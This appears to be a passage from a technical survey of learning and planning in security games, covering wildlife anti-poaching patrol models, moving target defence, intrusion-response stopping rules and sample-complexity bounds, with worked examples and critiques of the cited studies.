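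Suppose one guard protects two targets worth 0.7 and 0.3 to a rational attacker, and the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either. Two estimates are equally far from the truth:

| Estimated values | Coverage | Target attacked | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | second | 0.8 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | first | 0.4 |

With the true values, the loss would be 0.3. The second estimate does much less harm because it leads the attacker to the better-guarded target.

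A less accurate estimate of the attacker's values can produce a better plan. In Perrault and colleagues' example, the attacker values three targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the defender values them equally. The best coverage is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A defender who estimates the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 chooses this coverage and loses 0.5 on average. Estimates of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 are twice as close to the truth, but a defender who uses them moves some coverage to the third target and loses 0.63.

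Perrault and colleagues train the neural network that predicts attacks to maximise the defender's payoff. At each training step, a planner computes the best coverage for the network's predictions. The method estimates the payoff that coverage would have earned, then adjusts the network in the direction that would have increased it. This requires the derivative of the planner's solution with respect to the predictions, which is computed from a quadratic approximation around the solution.

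The defender also needs to know how the attacker would have responded to coverage the defender never tried. SUQR allows this by separating the effect of coverage from the attractiveness of the target. Suppose two targets with coverage 0.5 and 0 receive the same number of attacks, and the coverage weight is −4. The first target's attractiveness score must then be 2 higher than the second's. The model predicts that 98% of attacks would fall on the first target if the defender swapped the two coverage levels.

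The researchers tested the method on simulated attackers and on choices that people made in a laboratory game. In the human data, game-focused training gave the defender up to 28% more than a tuned two-stage method with 8 targets, and up to 66% more with 24, depending on the number of attacks per training game. These percentages appear to compare the two methods' gains over a defender who assumes that all targets are equally attractive. The difference between the methods was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8.

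The game-focused models predicted attacks less accurately, with an error score 2–20% higher than that of the two-stage models. In the simulations, their errors were smaller on the targets that mattered most to the defender's payoff and larger on the others. Their advantage in the simulations shrank as the data grew. None of these tests used ranger records, and each game lasted only one step. In a longer game, the payoff from a patrol includes its effect on later attacks, so the method would have to differentiate through a sequence of decisions.

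### Learning while patrolling

The defender can keep learning during the patrols instead of fitting a model once. A partially observed MDP (POMDP) describes a decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The decision-maker maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and uses it to plan.

Qian, Haskell and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning for Optimal Protector Strategies in Resource Conservation Games*, use a POMDP for illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico. The hidden part of the state is the value of each site, which the fishers know and the coast guard does not. The visible part is the number of times the coast guard has patrolled each site. In every round, the coast guard picks one site and a fisher picks another or the same one. The fisher treats the past frequency of patrols, $c_i$, as the probability of a patrol now. If the site is worth $u_i$ and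 the penalty for being caught is $P_i$, the fisher chooses site $i$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\lambda\,[\,c_iP_i+(1-c_i)u_i\,]}.$$

Each choice is evidence about the hidden values. Suppose one site is worth 3 and another is worth 1, and the coast guard thinks each is equally likely to be the richer one. If $\lambda$ is 1 and a fisher goes to the first site before any patrols have taken place, the coast guard's belief that this site is the richer one rises from 50% to 88%.

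The problem has too many states to plan for exactly. With four sites, five possible values per site and five rounds, it has 78,750 states, and two general POMDP solvers ran out of memory. Qian and colleagues' algorithm, GMOP, draws sets of site values from the current belief and simulates the future from each. It draws them by Gibbs sampling, which resamples one site's value at a time while holding the others fixed.

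In a smaller game with three sites, GMOP matched the general solvers, and looking further ahead made little difference. Against a fisher with $\lambda=0.5$, GMOP averaged a reward of 3.90 when it looked one round ahead and 3.91 when it looked five rounds ahead, while random patrols averaged 1.13. One reason may be that aircraft and satellites help the coast guard see every theft, so it never has to patrol a site just to learn about it. Each new patrol also changes the fisher's estimate less as the history grows.

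Rangers looking for snares have to visit an area to learn about it. *Restless Poachers* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) models this as a restless bandit. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the payoff only of the arm chosen. In a restless bandit, the arms also change when they are not chosen. Here each arm is a target with a hidden level of poaching, which tends to fall after a patrol and rise otherwise.

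One of the paper's examples has a target with low or high poaching. Patrols find signs of poaching 30% of the time when the level is low and 70% when it is high. If the level is low, it becomes high by the next round with probability 0.3 after a patrol and 0.6 without one. If it is already high, it stays high with probability 0.6 after a patrol and 0.9 without one. A ranger who starts with a 50% belief that the level is high would update it as follows:

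| This round | Belief that poaching is high next round |
|---|---|
| No patrol | 75% |
| Patrol finds signs of poaching | 51% |
| Patrol finds nothing | 39% |

The defender can estimate these probabilities from past patrols with expectation–maximisation. It uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each hidden level was in each past round, re-estimates the probabilities as if those results were correct, and repeats both steps.

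Qian and colleagues choose targets using the Whittle index. A target's index is the smallest payment that would make leaving it alone as good for the defender as patrolling it. The defender patrols the targets with the highest indices. This splits one problem with $n$ targets into $n$ problems with one target each. The method works only if a higher payment never makes patrolling more attractive. Qian and colleagues prove that this condition holds for some games with two poaching levels, including all those with a discount factor of at most 0.5, and give a numerical check for the rest.

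In a two-target game, the index policy earned a total reward of 3.174, close to the exact optimum of 3.180. A myopic policy, which looks only at the current round, earned 3.138, but in another example it did about as badly as choosing at random. Against simulated attackers, the restless bandit did about as well as UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, after 100 rounds of data, and clearly better with more data.

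The reward in this model is the number of finds, which can be a poor measure of protection. Suppose one team protects two targets like the one in the table. It finds signs of poaching in 47% of rounds if it always patrols the same target, and in 60% if it alternates. But the average number of targets with high poaching is 9/7 under both policies. Alternating produces more finds only because poaching recovers at each target before the team returns.

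In *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2020) also reward finding snares but assume that poachers do not react to patrols. The planner then only has to balance finding snares now with collecting data for later. The researchers first considered patrols purely for gathering information, but conservation experts told them that rangers could not spare the time. Relying on old records was not a good alternative, because in a simulation with 100 cells, a planner needed six years of data to identify the ten most important ones.

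Their algorithm, LIZARD, gives each combination of cell and effort level an optimistic estimate, and picks the affordable patrol with the highest total. If rangers have used a combination $n$ times by round $t$, the estimate is its average success plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{3\log t}{2n}}.$$

The extra term is large for combinations that rangers have rarely tried, which encourages them to explore. LIZARD also assumes that similar cells have similar success rates. By round 100, a combination that rangers have tried 80 times with 10% success has an optimistic estimate of 0.39. If another cell differs from it by at most 0.1 in expected success, the estimate for that cell at the same effort cannot exceed 0.49, even if rangers have never been there. More effort never lowers the success rate, so an estimate for a long patrol also limits the estimate for a shorter one. (The published formula has the two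 effort levels the wrong way round.)

The researchers tested LIZARD on a simulator fitted to patrol data from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They compared it with CUCB, which learns about each cell separately, and with MINION (Gholami, Yadav and colleagues, 2019), which switches between a model fitted to past data and FPL-UE. The table shows scores at day 500, on a scale where 0 matches a fixed plan based on 50 days of records and 100 matches the best possible plan.

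| Cells | Teams | LIZARD | CUCB | MINION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 93 | 57 | −39 |
| 25 | 5 | 71 | 68 | −10 |
| 100 | 5 | 83 | 51 | −14 |
| 100 | 10 | 72 | 49 | −14 |

Sharing information between cells helped most when there were few teams for the size of the area. The results do not show how well LIZARD would work if patrols deterred poachers. If patrols reduced poaching in a cell, rangers would later find less there than its earlier success rate suggested.

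### What an error in the transition function costs

An error in the estimated response affects every later period, because a wrong prediction about next month's poaching leads to a wrong prediction about next month's wildlife. We can bound this effect for a fixed policy $\pi$. Let $T$ be the true transition function and $\hat T$ the estimate. Suppose that, for every state and action, their distributions over next states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any set of next states differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

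Suppose first that the only payoff comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of wildlife that survives. Let $V_t(s)$ be the policy's true value from state $s$ at time $t$, and $\hat V_t(s)$ its value under the estimate. Then

$$V_t(s)-\hat V_t(s)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}\Bigl[\bigl(T(s,a,s')-\hat T(s,a,s')\bigr)\hat V_{t+1}(s')+T(s,a,s')\bigl(V_{t+1}(s')-\hat V_{t+1}(s')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

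The first part of the sum is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, because $\hat V_{t+1}$ lies between 0 and 1. The second part is an average of the errors one step later. The error is zero at the end and each step adds at most $\varepsilon$, so the total over $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. With an error of 0.01 per month, the value over a year could be wrong by up to 0.12.

This is close to the worst case. If a population has a 1% chance of being wiped out each month, a planner that assumes no risk predicts that the population is certain to survive the year, but its true chance is 89%.

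If every step has its own payoff between 0 and 1, an early error can affect all the later payoffs. An error in the transition after step $t$ can reduce the total payoff by up to $(H-t)\,\varepsilon$, so the combined loss from these errors is at most $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$. For the same year, that is 0.66 out of a possible 12.

The best policy for the estimated model can fall short of the true optimum by up to $2H\varepsilon$, twice the bound, because the estimated value may be $H\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen policy and $H\varepsilon$ too low for the truly best one.

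In a park, $\varepsilon$ applies to all the cells together. If the estimated chance of a snare is off by 0.01 in each of 25 cells, the joint distribution can be off by up to 0.22. Over five periods the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The actual loss is usually much smaller because an error in one cell affects mainly the wildlife in and around that cell. The bound also requires accurate estimates everywhere the policy might lead. Ranger records are least reliable in places that rangers seldom visit, and a new policy may send them to those places.

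### Minimax regret and MIRROR

A defender who can give only a range for each parameter could choose the policy with the best worst-case payoff, as the Los Angeles Metro researchers did with sampled delays. But the worst case may be one in which no policy does well. Minimax regret instead compares each policy with the best one for the same parameters. If $r(\pi,z)$ is the payoff of policy $\pi$ under parameters $z$, and $\pi^*(z)$ is the best policy for those parameters, the defender solves

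$$\min_\pi\max_z\;\bigl[r(\pi^*(z),z)-r(\pi,z)\bigr].$$

This differs from the regret of an online learner, which accumulates over rounds of actual play. Suppose there are only two policies, and the payoff is the number of animals alive at the end.

| Policy | Few poachers | Many poachers | Lowest payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread patrols out | 100 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Guard one sanctuary | 70 | 35 | 35 | 30 |

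The worst-case rule selects the sanctuary, which saves five more animals than spreading out if there are many poachers but 30 fewer if there are few. Minimax regret selects spreading out, which has a maximum regret of five animals. Choosing at random, with probability 6/7 of spreading out and 1/7 of the sanctuary, reduces this to an average regret of 4.3 in either case.

Xu and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a zero-sum game between the defender, who picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks the parameters that cause the most regret. Their algorithm, MIRROR, follows the steps of double oracle and uses reinforcement learning for the best responses, as DeDOL does. The defender's best response is a policy trained against nature's current mixture of parameters, and nature's is the set of parameters that gives the defender's current mixture of policies the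 highest regret.

Nature's best response is harder to find than the defender's because changing the parameters may also change the best policy. MIRROR therefore trains a rival policy together with the parameters, sometimes updating either one alone and sometimes both. The defender can simply maximise the average payoff, because the best possible payoff under each set of parameters does not depend on the defender's choice.

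Xu and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets as close as desired to the minimax regret in a finite number of rounds if both searches find exact best responses. In practice the searches are inexact, and a policy trained for one set of parameters sometimes did worse on those parameters than a policy trained for another set. MIRROR therefore also trains policies on slightly altered parameters and adds them all to the game. The experiments ran for at most ten rounds.

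The simulations used 25 to 100 cells and a model based on the Ugandan data. In the standard setting, the defender had 25 cells, five periods and enough effort to cover five cells fully. The attractiveness of each cell could vary over a range of 3, which corresponds to a twentyfold difference in the odds of a snare. The researchers compared MIRROR with four alternatives:

- a policy that assumes every parameter is in the middle of its range
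- a random policy
- robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains against parameters chosen to minimise the payoff
- a version of the same method that trains against parameters chosen to maximise regret.

MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting, averaged over 30 trials. Its advantage grew with the number of periods because the regret of the alternatives rose much faster. Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 15 hours of computing a month acceptable, since rangers usually plan patrols monthly.

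The reported regret is probably too low for every method, because the comparison uses only the best policies and worst parameters that the algorithms happened to find. All methods were compared against the same set, so their ranking is more reliable than the absolute figures. The uncertainty also covers only the attractiveness of the cells. The strength of deterrence is assumed to be known, although it is one of the hardest things to estimate from ranger records. The standard simulation sets $\beta$ to −5, so a full-effort patrol cuts the odds of a snare in the next period by more than 99%. The fitted coefficients lie between −0.04 and −0.31, but they use a different scale of effort and are not directly comparable. If the real effect were weak, planning ahead for deterrence would be less valuable.

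### Field tests

Researchers have tested predictions of poaching in real parks. Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014) developed PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, with researchers at Queen Elizabeth National Park and introduced it in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*. Xu (2022), in *Learning and Planning Under Uncertainty for Wildlife Conservation*, lists field tests in Cambodia and Belize. In the LIZARD paper, Xu and colleagues cite field experiments in which predictions of poaching performed well, but describe deploying LIZARD itself as the next step. They tested both LIZARD and MIRROR only in simulation. Work from 2025 on a tiger habitat in Northeast China included a completed case study on real data but had not yet led to changes in the patrols.

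A successful test of predictions shows that rangers find more snares where a model predicts them. Such predictions are useful even if the model leaves out deterrence, because rangers can remove the snares. But the test does not show that planning a sequence of patrols in advance protects more animals than making a new plan each month from the latest predictions. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign the two kinds of planning to comparable areas and follow those areas for several seasons.

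They would also need a measure other than the number of snares rangers find. Rangers may find fewer snares because a policy deters poachers, or because it drives them into a nearby valley that nobody patrols. Wildlife counts, or snare surveys on routes that do not depend on the patrol plan, would distinguish the two.

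## Learning a policy when the transition probabilities are unknown

Learning a policy by trial and error is more practical for the defender of a computer network, who can simulate thousands of attacks on a copy of the network, than for rangers, who get only a few patrols a month to learn from. Researchers have used both planning and learning on one network security problem, moving target defence. Attackers usually study a system before they attack it, so the defender keeps changing its configuration to make their knowledge outdated. Each change uses resources and may interrupt the service, so the defender has to decide which configuration to switch to and when.

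### Planning with known rates

In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, Li, Shen and Zheng (2020) plan the moves of a web application that can use either of two programming languages and either of two databases. The table gives the cost $m_{ij}$ of moving from configuration $i$ to configuration $j$, which is the same in both directions. Updating the application without changing its configuration has a cost of 2 and also removes any intruder.

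| What changes | Move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language | between PHP and Python, keeping MySQL | 4 |
| Language | between PHP and Python, keeping PostgreSQL | 12 |
| Database | between MySQL and PostgreSQL, keeping Python | 7 |
| Database | between MySQL and PostgreSQL, keeping PHP | 8 |
| Both | between PHP with MySQL and Python with PostgreSQL | 12 |
| Both | between Python with MySQL and PHP with PostgreSQL | 11 |

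In configuration $i$, the defender chooses the probability $p_{ij}$ of moving to each configuration $j$ and the length $\tau_i$ of the period that follows. The attacker knows this policy and the previous configuration, but not the current one. Each type of attacker picks the attack that pays it most on average. The attack works only against some configurations and takes a random time, and if it succeeds, the attacker holds the system for the rest of the period. The defender's average cost for the period is

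$$c(i)=\sum_j p_{ij}\Bigl[m_{ij}+\sum_l \pi_l\,C^l_j\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,\tau_i-\xi^l_j)\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where $\pi_l$ is the share of attackers of type $l$, $\xi^l_j$ is the time that type's attack takes against configuration $j$, and $C^l_j$ is the defender's loss per unit of time while the attacker is in control.

This is a semi-Markov decision process, an MDP whose steps can differ in length. The defender wants the lowest long-run cost per unit of time. Li and colleagues convert the problem into an ordinary MDP with short steps of equal length $g$. The cost becomes $c(i)/\tau_i$, and the system moves to another configuration $j$ in each step with probability $g\,p_{ij}/\tau_i$. For example, suppose $g$ is 0.05 and the system always moves after 2 units of time. In the converted problem, it leaves with probability 0.025 per step, so it stays for 40 steps on average, which is also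 2 units of time.

Writing $\tilde p_{ij}$ for the converted probabilities, value iteration repeats the update

$$V_t(i)=\min_{p_i,\,\tau_i}\Bigl[\frac{c(i)}{\tau_i}+\kappa_t\sum_j\tilde p_{ij}\,V_{t-1}(j)\Bigr],$$

where $\kappa_t$ starts at 1/2 and rises towards 1, which ensures convergence. The algorithm stops when the changes in the four values differ by less than 0.1. In the tests it tried 26 period lengths, from 0.1 to 2.6, and solved a mixed-integer program for each one to find the best probabilities. One round of updates therefore took 104 programs.

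The attack data came from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of software flaws with severity ratings. Li and colleagues used each flaw's impact score as the defender's loss per unit of time and its exploitability score as the rate at which attacks succeed. The "known" rates are therefore converted from ratings rather than measured, and they make attacks very fast. An exploitability score of 10 means an average attack time of 0.1 units, so an attack that works against the system's configuration leaves it compromised for about 96% of a 2.6-unit period.

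The resulting policy had a much lower cost than moving at random or using the same probabilities in every configuration, partly because it could take indirect routes. Moving directly from PHP with MySQL to Python with PostgreSQL costs 12, but changing the language first and then the database costs 4 + 7 = 11. Some of the advantage over the fixed probabilities may come from the solver's approximation of that strategy's migration costs.

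In many cases, the best policy was to stop switching configurations. Li and colleagues multiplied the migration costs by a weight between 0 and 2.5. With periods of fixed length, the system settled on PHP with PostgreSQL for weights from 0.4 to 1.6. When the defender could also choose the timing, it settled on another safe configuration, Python with PostgreSQL, for weights of 0.9 or more, and it chose the longest period allowed for all weights above 0.3. Li and colleagues also found that control over timing helped the two simpler strategies more than the full policy, because the full policy could already avoid moves by staying put.

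### Learning the same kind of policy by trial and error

Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, argue that security experts cannot realistically supply all these numbers in advance. Their method, Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning, uses experience to estimate the long-run value of each combination of actions. It uses the same four configurations and three types of attacker: a database hacker with 269 possible attacks, a "script kiddie" with 34 and a mainstream hacker with 48. The defender knows how common each type is.

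The method starts from a uniformly random policy and repeats these steps:

1. Draw an attacker type $l$ for the current configuration $s$.
2. Choose the defender's action $d$ and the attacker's action $a$ from their current policies, with an occasional random action for exploration.
3. Observe both players' rewards and the next configuration $s'$.
4. Update the estimates for that combination of actions.
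5. Treat the estimates for $s$ as the payoffs of a one-shot Bayesian Stackelberg game, solve it, and use the solution as the new policy and values for $s$.

The update for the defender is

$$Q_D^l(s,d,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q_D^l(s,d,a)+\eta\,\bigl[r_D+\gamma V_D(s')\bigr],$$

where $r_D$ is the defender's reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\eta$ the learning rate. The attacker's update has the same form. Suppose the current estimate is −5, the reward is −2 and the next configuration is worth −3. With $\gamma=0.8$ and $\eta=0.06$, the new evidence suggests a value of −2 + 0.8 × (−3) = −4.4, and the estimate rises slightly to −4.96.

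Step 5 solves the game for all the types, although only one has just attacked, because a change in the defender's policy can change the other types' responses too.

Sengupta and Kambhampati compared the method with random moves, with an earlier policy that ignores the current configuration, and with a bandit-based learner that does not model the attacker's response. Their method beat random moves in all four configurations. In two of them, it also beat the earlier policy and the bandit-based learner, and its reward came close to the maximum. In the remaining two, it matched the bandit-based learner. The bandit-based learner could get stuck in a cycle because whenever it moved towards a promising configuration, the attacker switched to an attack that made it unattractive. One run of Stackelberg Q-learning took about two and a half minutes, while a version based on Nash equilibria did not finish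 within an hour.

In this test, the learner was not given the transition probabilities and payoffs, but the simulator contained them. The simulator also reported the attacker's rewards, which a real attacker would not reveal. Sengupta and Kambhampati accept this because learning from a real attacker would take far too many attacks. The approach would be more useful if the simulator measured the effects of moves and attacks on a working copy of the system, but they leave that for later work.

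### When a game in each state gives the wrong answer

Sengupta and Kambhampati state that a policy is the best commitment exactly when it solves the small commitment game in every state, and that their method converges to such a policy. The earlier loitering game, where the attacker leaves if the defender is strict a third of the time, is a counterexample. If both players have a discount factor of 1/2, that commitment earns the defender 2.

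Solving the game state by state never converges to that policy or any other. The defender's value in the first state cycles through 3, 1.5 and 1, and no set of values is self-consistent. If the state's value to the attacker is positive, the defender ends up being strict, which makes that value negative. If it is zero or negative, the attacker leaves even when the defender is lenient, so the defender is lenient and the value becomes positive again.

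The method fails here for the same reason as value iteration. A related problem is that a tiny change in the attacker's estimated values can change its response and make the defender's value jump. The convergence proof does not account for this, because it compares two sets of estimates as if the attacker would respond in the same way under both.

This does not undermine the web application results, because the defender alone decides the next configuration in that game. The attacker's choice has no effect on its own future, so Bucarey and colleagues' result for such games applies, though a policy with memory may still do better. The same holds for Li and colleagues' model. But Sengupta and Kambhampati also tested their method on a cloud network where a successful attack moves the intruder deeper into the system and the players' payoffs are not opposites. Their method did at least as well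 as the alternatives in that test, but neither of the known guarantees covers this kind of game.

### Estimating the attackers while defending

Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024), in *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense*, let the defender learn from real attacks. The defender knows the result of every move and how much harm each known type of attacker can do, but not which types will attack. After every step, it learns whether an attack succeeded and, if possible, which type was responsible. It then updates its estimates and solves the MDP again.

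For every move from configuration $s$ by action $a$, the defender keeps a count $n_l$ of successful attacks by each type $l$. At each step it halves all the counts and adds 1 for a new success. The estimated share of each type is proportional to

$$\frac{n_l}{\mu_l},$$

where $\mu_l$ is the type's success rate against the new configuration. Dividing by the success rate corrects for failed attacks. If two types have equal counts and success rates of 0.7 and 0.32, the less successful type must have attacked more often, and its estimated share is 69%.

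Halving the counts helps the defender react quickly but makes the estimates very noisy, because the latest success always accounts for more than half of the total count for that move. The method also assumes that someone attacks at every step. If the attacks stopped, all the counts would shrink together and the estimated shares would stay the same, so the defender would maintain protection it no longer needed.

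"Factored" in the title means that the model describes a configuration by its parts, such as language and database, and approximates its value by a weighted sum of features of those parts. A system with ten parts and two options for each has 1,024 configurations and more than a million possible moves between them, so handling each one separately soon becomes impractical. The tests had only four configurations, so they provide little evidence of how much factoring helps in larger systems.

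Bose and colleagues compared the method with a bandit algorithm based on Follow the Perturbed Leader, with a greedy rule that chooses randomly 20% of the time, and with random moves. Some tests introduced an unknown attacker for the middle third of 1,000 steps. In others, attackers estimated the defender's policy and chose the most harmful attack. The new method earned a higher average reward, by the margins shown in the table.

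| Test | Than the bandit algorithm | Than the greedy rule | Than random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application, unknown attacker | 13% | 34% | 56% |
| Web application, most harmful attacks | 15% | 20% | 52% |
| Two network nodes, unknown attacker | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Two network nodes, most harmful attacks | 26% | 12% | 26% |

These percentages depend on a constant reward of 200 per step, from which the defender's losses are subtracted. If two methods averaged rewards of 170 and 150 per step, for example, the first would have a 13% higher reward but 40% lower losses.

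The web application test with the unknown attacker is also easier than it looks because, by the published success rates and losses, Python with PostgreSQL is the safest configuration throughout. Its expected loss is about 17 per step at first, compared with 28 for the next best, and about 1 while the unknown attacker dominates, compared with 64. Since the best configuration never changes, the test mainly measures how quickly each method finds one good configuration and stays there. The bandit algorithm and the greedy rule do worse partly because they tend to avoid moves that add to the loss now but reduce it later.

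Bose and colleagues also prove that no defender can guarantee low regret against every attacker who reacts to past moves. They measure regret against a defender who keeps one configuration from the start, allowing for how the attacker would have reacted to it. In their construction, one configuration is a trap. A defender who uses it in the first step earns nothing in later steps, while any other defender earns 1 per step. With four configurations, an attacker who knows the defender's probabilities can choose as the trap one that the defender has at least a 25% chance of using first, so the regret over $T$ further steps is at least $T/4$. In practice, the trap might be an early breach that leaves a permanent back door. Learning cannot help because the defender makes the mistake before having any evidence.

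### Deciding when to respond to an intrusion

Moving target defence assumes that an attack is always coming, but a network operator more often has to decide whether an unusual number of alerts means an intrusion is under way. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, by Hammar and Stadler (2022), treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which a player watches a random process and chooses when to act.

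The defender has seven measures, which it must use in a fixed order. The mildest revokes user certificates, and the last blocks all outside traffic, which stops any intruder but also cuts off the customers. The attacker chooses when to begin an intrusion and when to leave. The defender loses something in every step of an intrusion, and it loses more from a false alarm when it has fewer measures left. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's.

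The defender sees only the alerts, so it plans with a belief $b$, the probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose $\hat b$ is this probability after allowing for the chance that an intrusion has just begun. If the defender then observes an alert level $o$, the new belief is

$$b'=\frac{\hat b\,f(o\mid\text{intrusion})}{\hat b\,f(o\mid\text{intrusion})+(1-\hat b)\,f(o\mid\text{no intrusion})},$$

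where $f$ gives the probability of each alert level. Suppose a burst of alerts occurs in 30% of steps during an intrusion and 2% of steps otherwise. With $\hat b=0.1$, one burst raises the belief to 63%, and a quiet step then lowers it to about 54% if we ignore the chance that an intrusion starts in between. The calculation of $\hat b$ uses the attacker's assumed strategy, so the belief will be wrong if the attacker behaves differently.

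Hammar and Stadler prove that, against any fixed attacker strategy, the defender has a best response that consists of thresholds. With $l$ measures left, it acts when $b$ reaches a threshold $\alpha_l$, and

$$\alpha_1\ge\alpha_2\ge\dots\ge\alpha_7.$$

The defender therefore needs the most evidence before it uses the last measure. The proof requires that higher alert levels always be stronger evidence of an intrusion, which was true of almost all the alert levels in the data. Thresholds make learning much easier because only seven numbers need adjusting for the defender's response and 14 for the attacker's.

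To estimate the alert probabilities, Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a 31-component network, with simulated customers and real intrusion detection software. They recorded 23,000 steps of 30 seconds each, about eight days in total, and fitted one distribution of alerts for normal operation and another for intrusions. They then used fictitious self-play in a faster simulation to learn the players' strategies. In each round, each player finds a best response to the average of the other's past strategies and adds it to its own list of strategies.

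To improve a response with thresholds $\theta$, the algorithm nudges all of them up or down at random and runs one simulation with the nudge and one with the opposite nudge. It estimates the effect of threshold $k$ as

$$\frac{J(\theta+c\Delta)-J(\theta-c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_k},$$

where $J$ is the simulated payoff, $c$ is a small number and each $\Delta_k$ is 1 or −1. This takes only two simulations per step, however many thresholds there are. The individual estimates are noisy, but the errors tend to cancel out over many steps.

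After 500 rounds, or about five hours of computing, neither player could gain much by changing strategy. The learned strategy performed almost as well on the network copy as in the simulation. Two simple rules, one that acted on every alert and one that acted whenever the detection software had dropped 100 packets, got worse as the attacker adapted. The threshold method approached equilibrium much faster than a neural network method that did not use thresholds.

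The defender was worst off when it believed there was a 25% chance of an intrusion. If it is certain of an intrusion, it acts at once, so the attacker does best to leave. At 25%, the defender has to risk either disrupting the service for nothing or letting an intruder continue.

The belief changes with every new alert, but the fitted distributions and the thresholds stay fixed. If normal traffic changes, someone has to record new data and train again. The simulated customers arrived at a constant average rate, while the number of real customers varies with the time of day. Once inside, the simulated intruder picked its actions at random, so the test did not include an intruder who deliberately kept the number of alerts low. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their model covers only the timing of actions, and they plan to let the defender choose which measure to take.

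### How many samples a commitment needs

None of these experiments shows how much data a defender needs. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, by Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), gives bounds on this amount for a learner who can try any pair of actions and see a noisy reward for each player. The learner controls the attacker's actions too, as with Q-learning in a simulator. In the basic model, the attacker sees the defender's action before responding.

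Near-ties in the attacker's payoffs cause a difficulty that more data may not remove. Suppose the defender chooses between two configurations. The second always gives the defender a payoff of 0.5. Against the first, the attacker can use a harmless attack, which gives the defender 1, or a harmful one, which gives the defender 0. The first configuration is best if the attacker's payoff is slightly higher for the harmless attack, and the second is best if it is slightly higher for the harmful one.

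To tell two noisy averages apart when they differ by $\delta$, the learner needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ observations, or about a million for a difference of 0.001. For any number of observations, some game has a difference too small to detect. Bai and colleagues prove that for any learning method and any amount of data, there is a game with two actions per player in which the method loses at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/3. The loss is this large because the defender's payoff can drop suddenly at the border between two attacker responses, which is also why small errors in coverage can cause large losses.

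They therefore measure success against a cautious standard. Let $\phi_\varepsilon(d)$ be the defender's lowest payoff from action $d$ if the attacker may choose any response within $\varepsilon$ of its best. The gap is

$$\text{gap}_\varepsilon=\max_d\phi_0(d)-\max_d\phi_\varepsilon(d).$$

With $A$ actions for the defender and $B$ for the attacker, their algorithm comes within $\text{gap}_\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ of the best payoff, using a number of samples of order

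$$\frac{AB}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than this order in general. In the example, if the harmless attack pays the attacker 0.01 more and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the learner has to allow for the harmful attack. The gap is then 0.5, and the learner can do no better than the safe configuration. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, the gap disappears.

The web application has four configurations and 351 attacks. If all the attacks are treated as those of a single attacker, the formula gives about 560,000 samples for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 56 million for $\varepsilon=0.005$, before constants. Bai and colleagues show that if the rewards depend linearly on $d$ features of the actions, the number of samples is of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is 40,000 for ten features and $\varepsilon=0.05$. If the players' payoffs are opposites, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$,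 because two responses that are almost equally good for the attacker are almost equally bad for the defender.

They also study a defender whose single action sets up an MDP for the attacker, as when a network operator fixes the defences and an intruder then moves through the network. The number of simulated intrusions needed is of order

$$\frac{H^5S^2AB}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for $H$ steps and $S$ states. With ten steps, 20 states, four defences, ten attacker actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to 160 billion. The bound describes the worst case, but it gives some idea of how much harder it is to predict a sequence of attacks than a single one.

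In a game where both players act in every state, a short-sighted attacker is easier to learn about than a patient one. A short-sighted attacker's response depends only on its immediate rewards, so errors in the estimated transition probabilities affect how the defender values that response but not which response it predicts. With a patient attacker, the same errors also distort the estimates of the attacker's future payoffs. If two attacks are nearly tied for the attacker, the defender can then predict the wrong one and receive a much lower payoff, even if it knows all the immediate rewards exactly.

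The methods make very different demands on the defender's knowledge and on the attacker.

| Method | What the defender must know or observe | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | all costs, attack times and shares of attacker types | knows the policy and the last configuration; maximises its payoff in each period |
| Sengupta and Kambhampati | shares of types; both players' rewards in a simulator | knows the policy and responds optimally |
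| Bose and colleagues | the harm each known type can do; the outcome of each attack | any, if its behaviour changes slowly between updates |
| Hammar and Stadler | alert probabilities and the costs of each measure | sees everything; has opposite payoffs; chooses only the timing |
| Bai and colleagues | noisy rewards for any pair of actions | responds optimally; breaks ties against the defender |

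### Learning a model or learning values directly

Bose and colleagues' method is model-based because it estimates how the attackers behave and then plans with those estimates. Q-learning is model-free. It estimates the value of actions directly, without estimating the underlying probabilities or costs.

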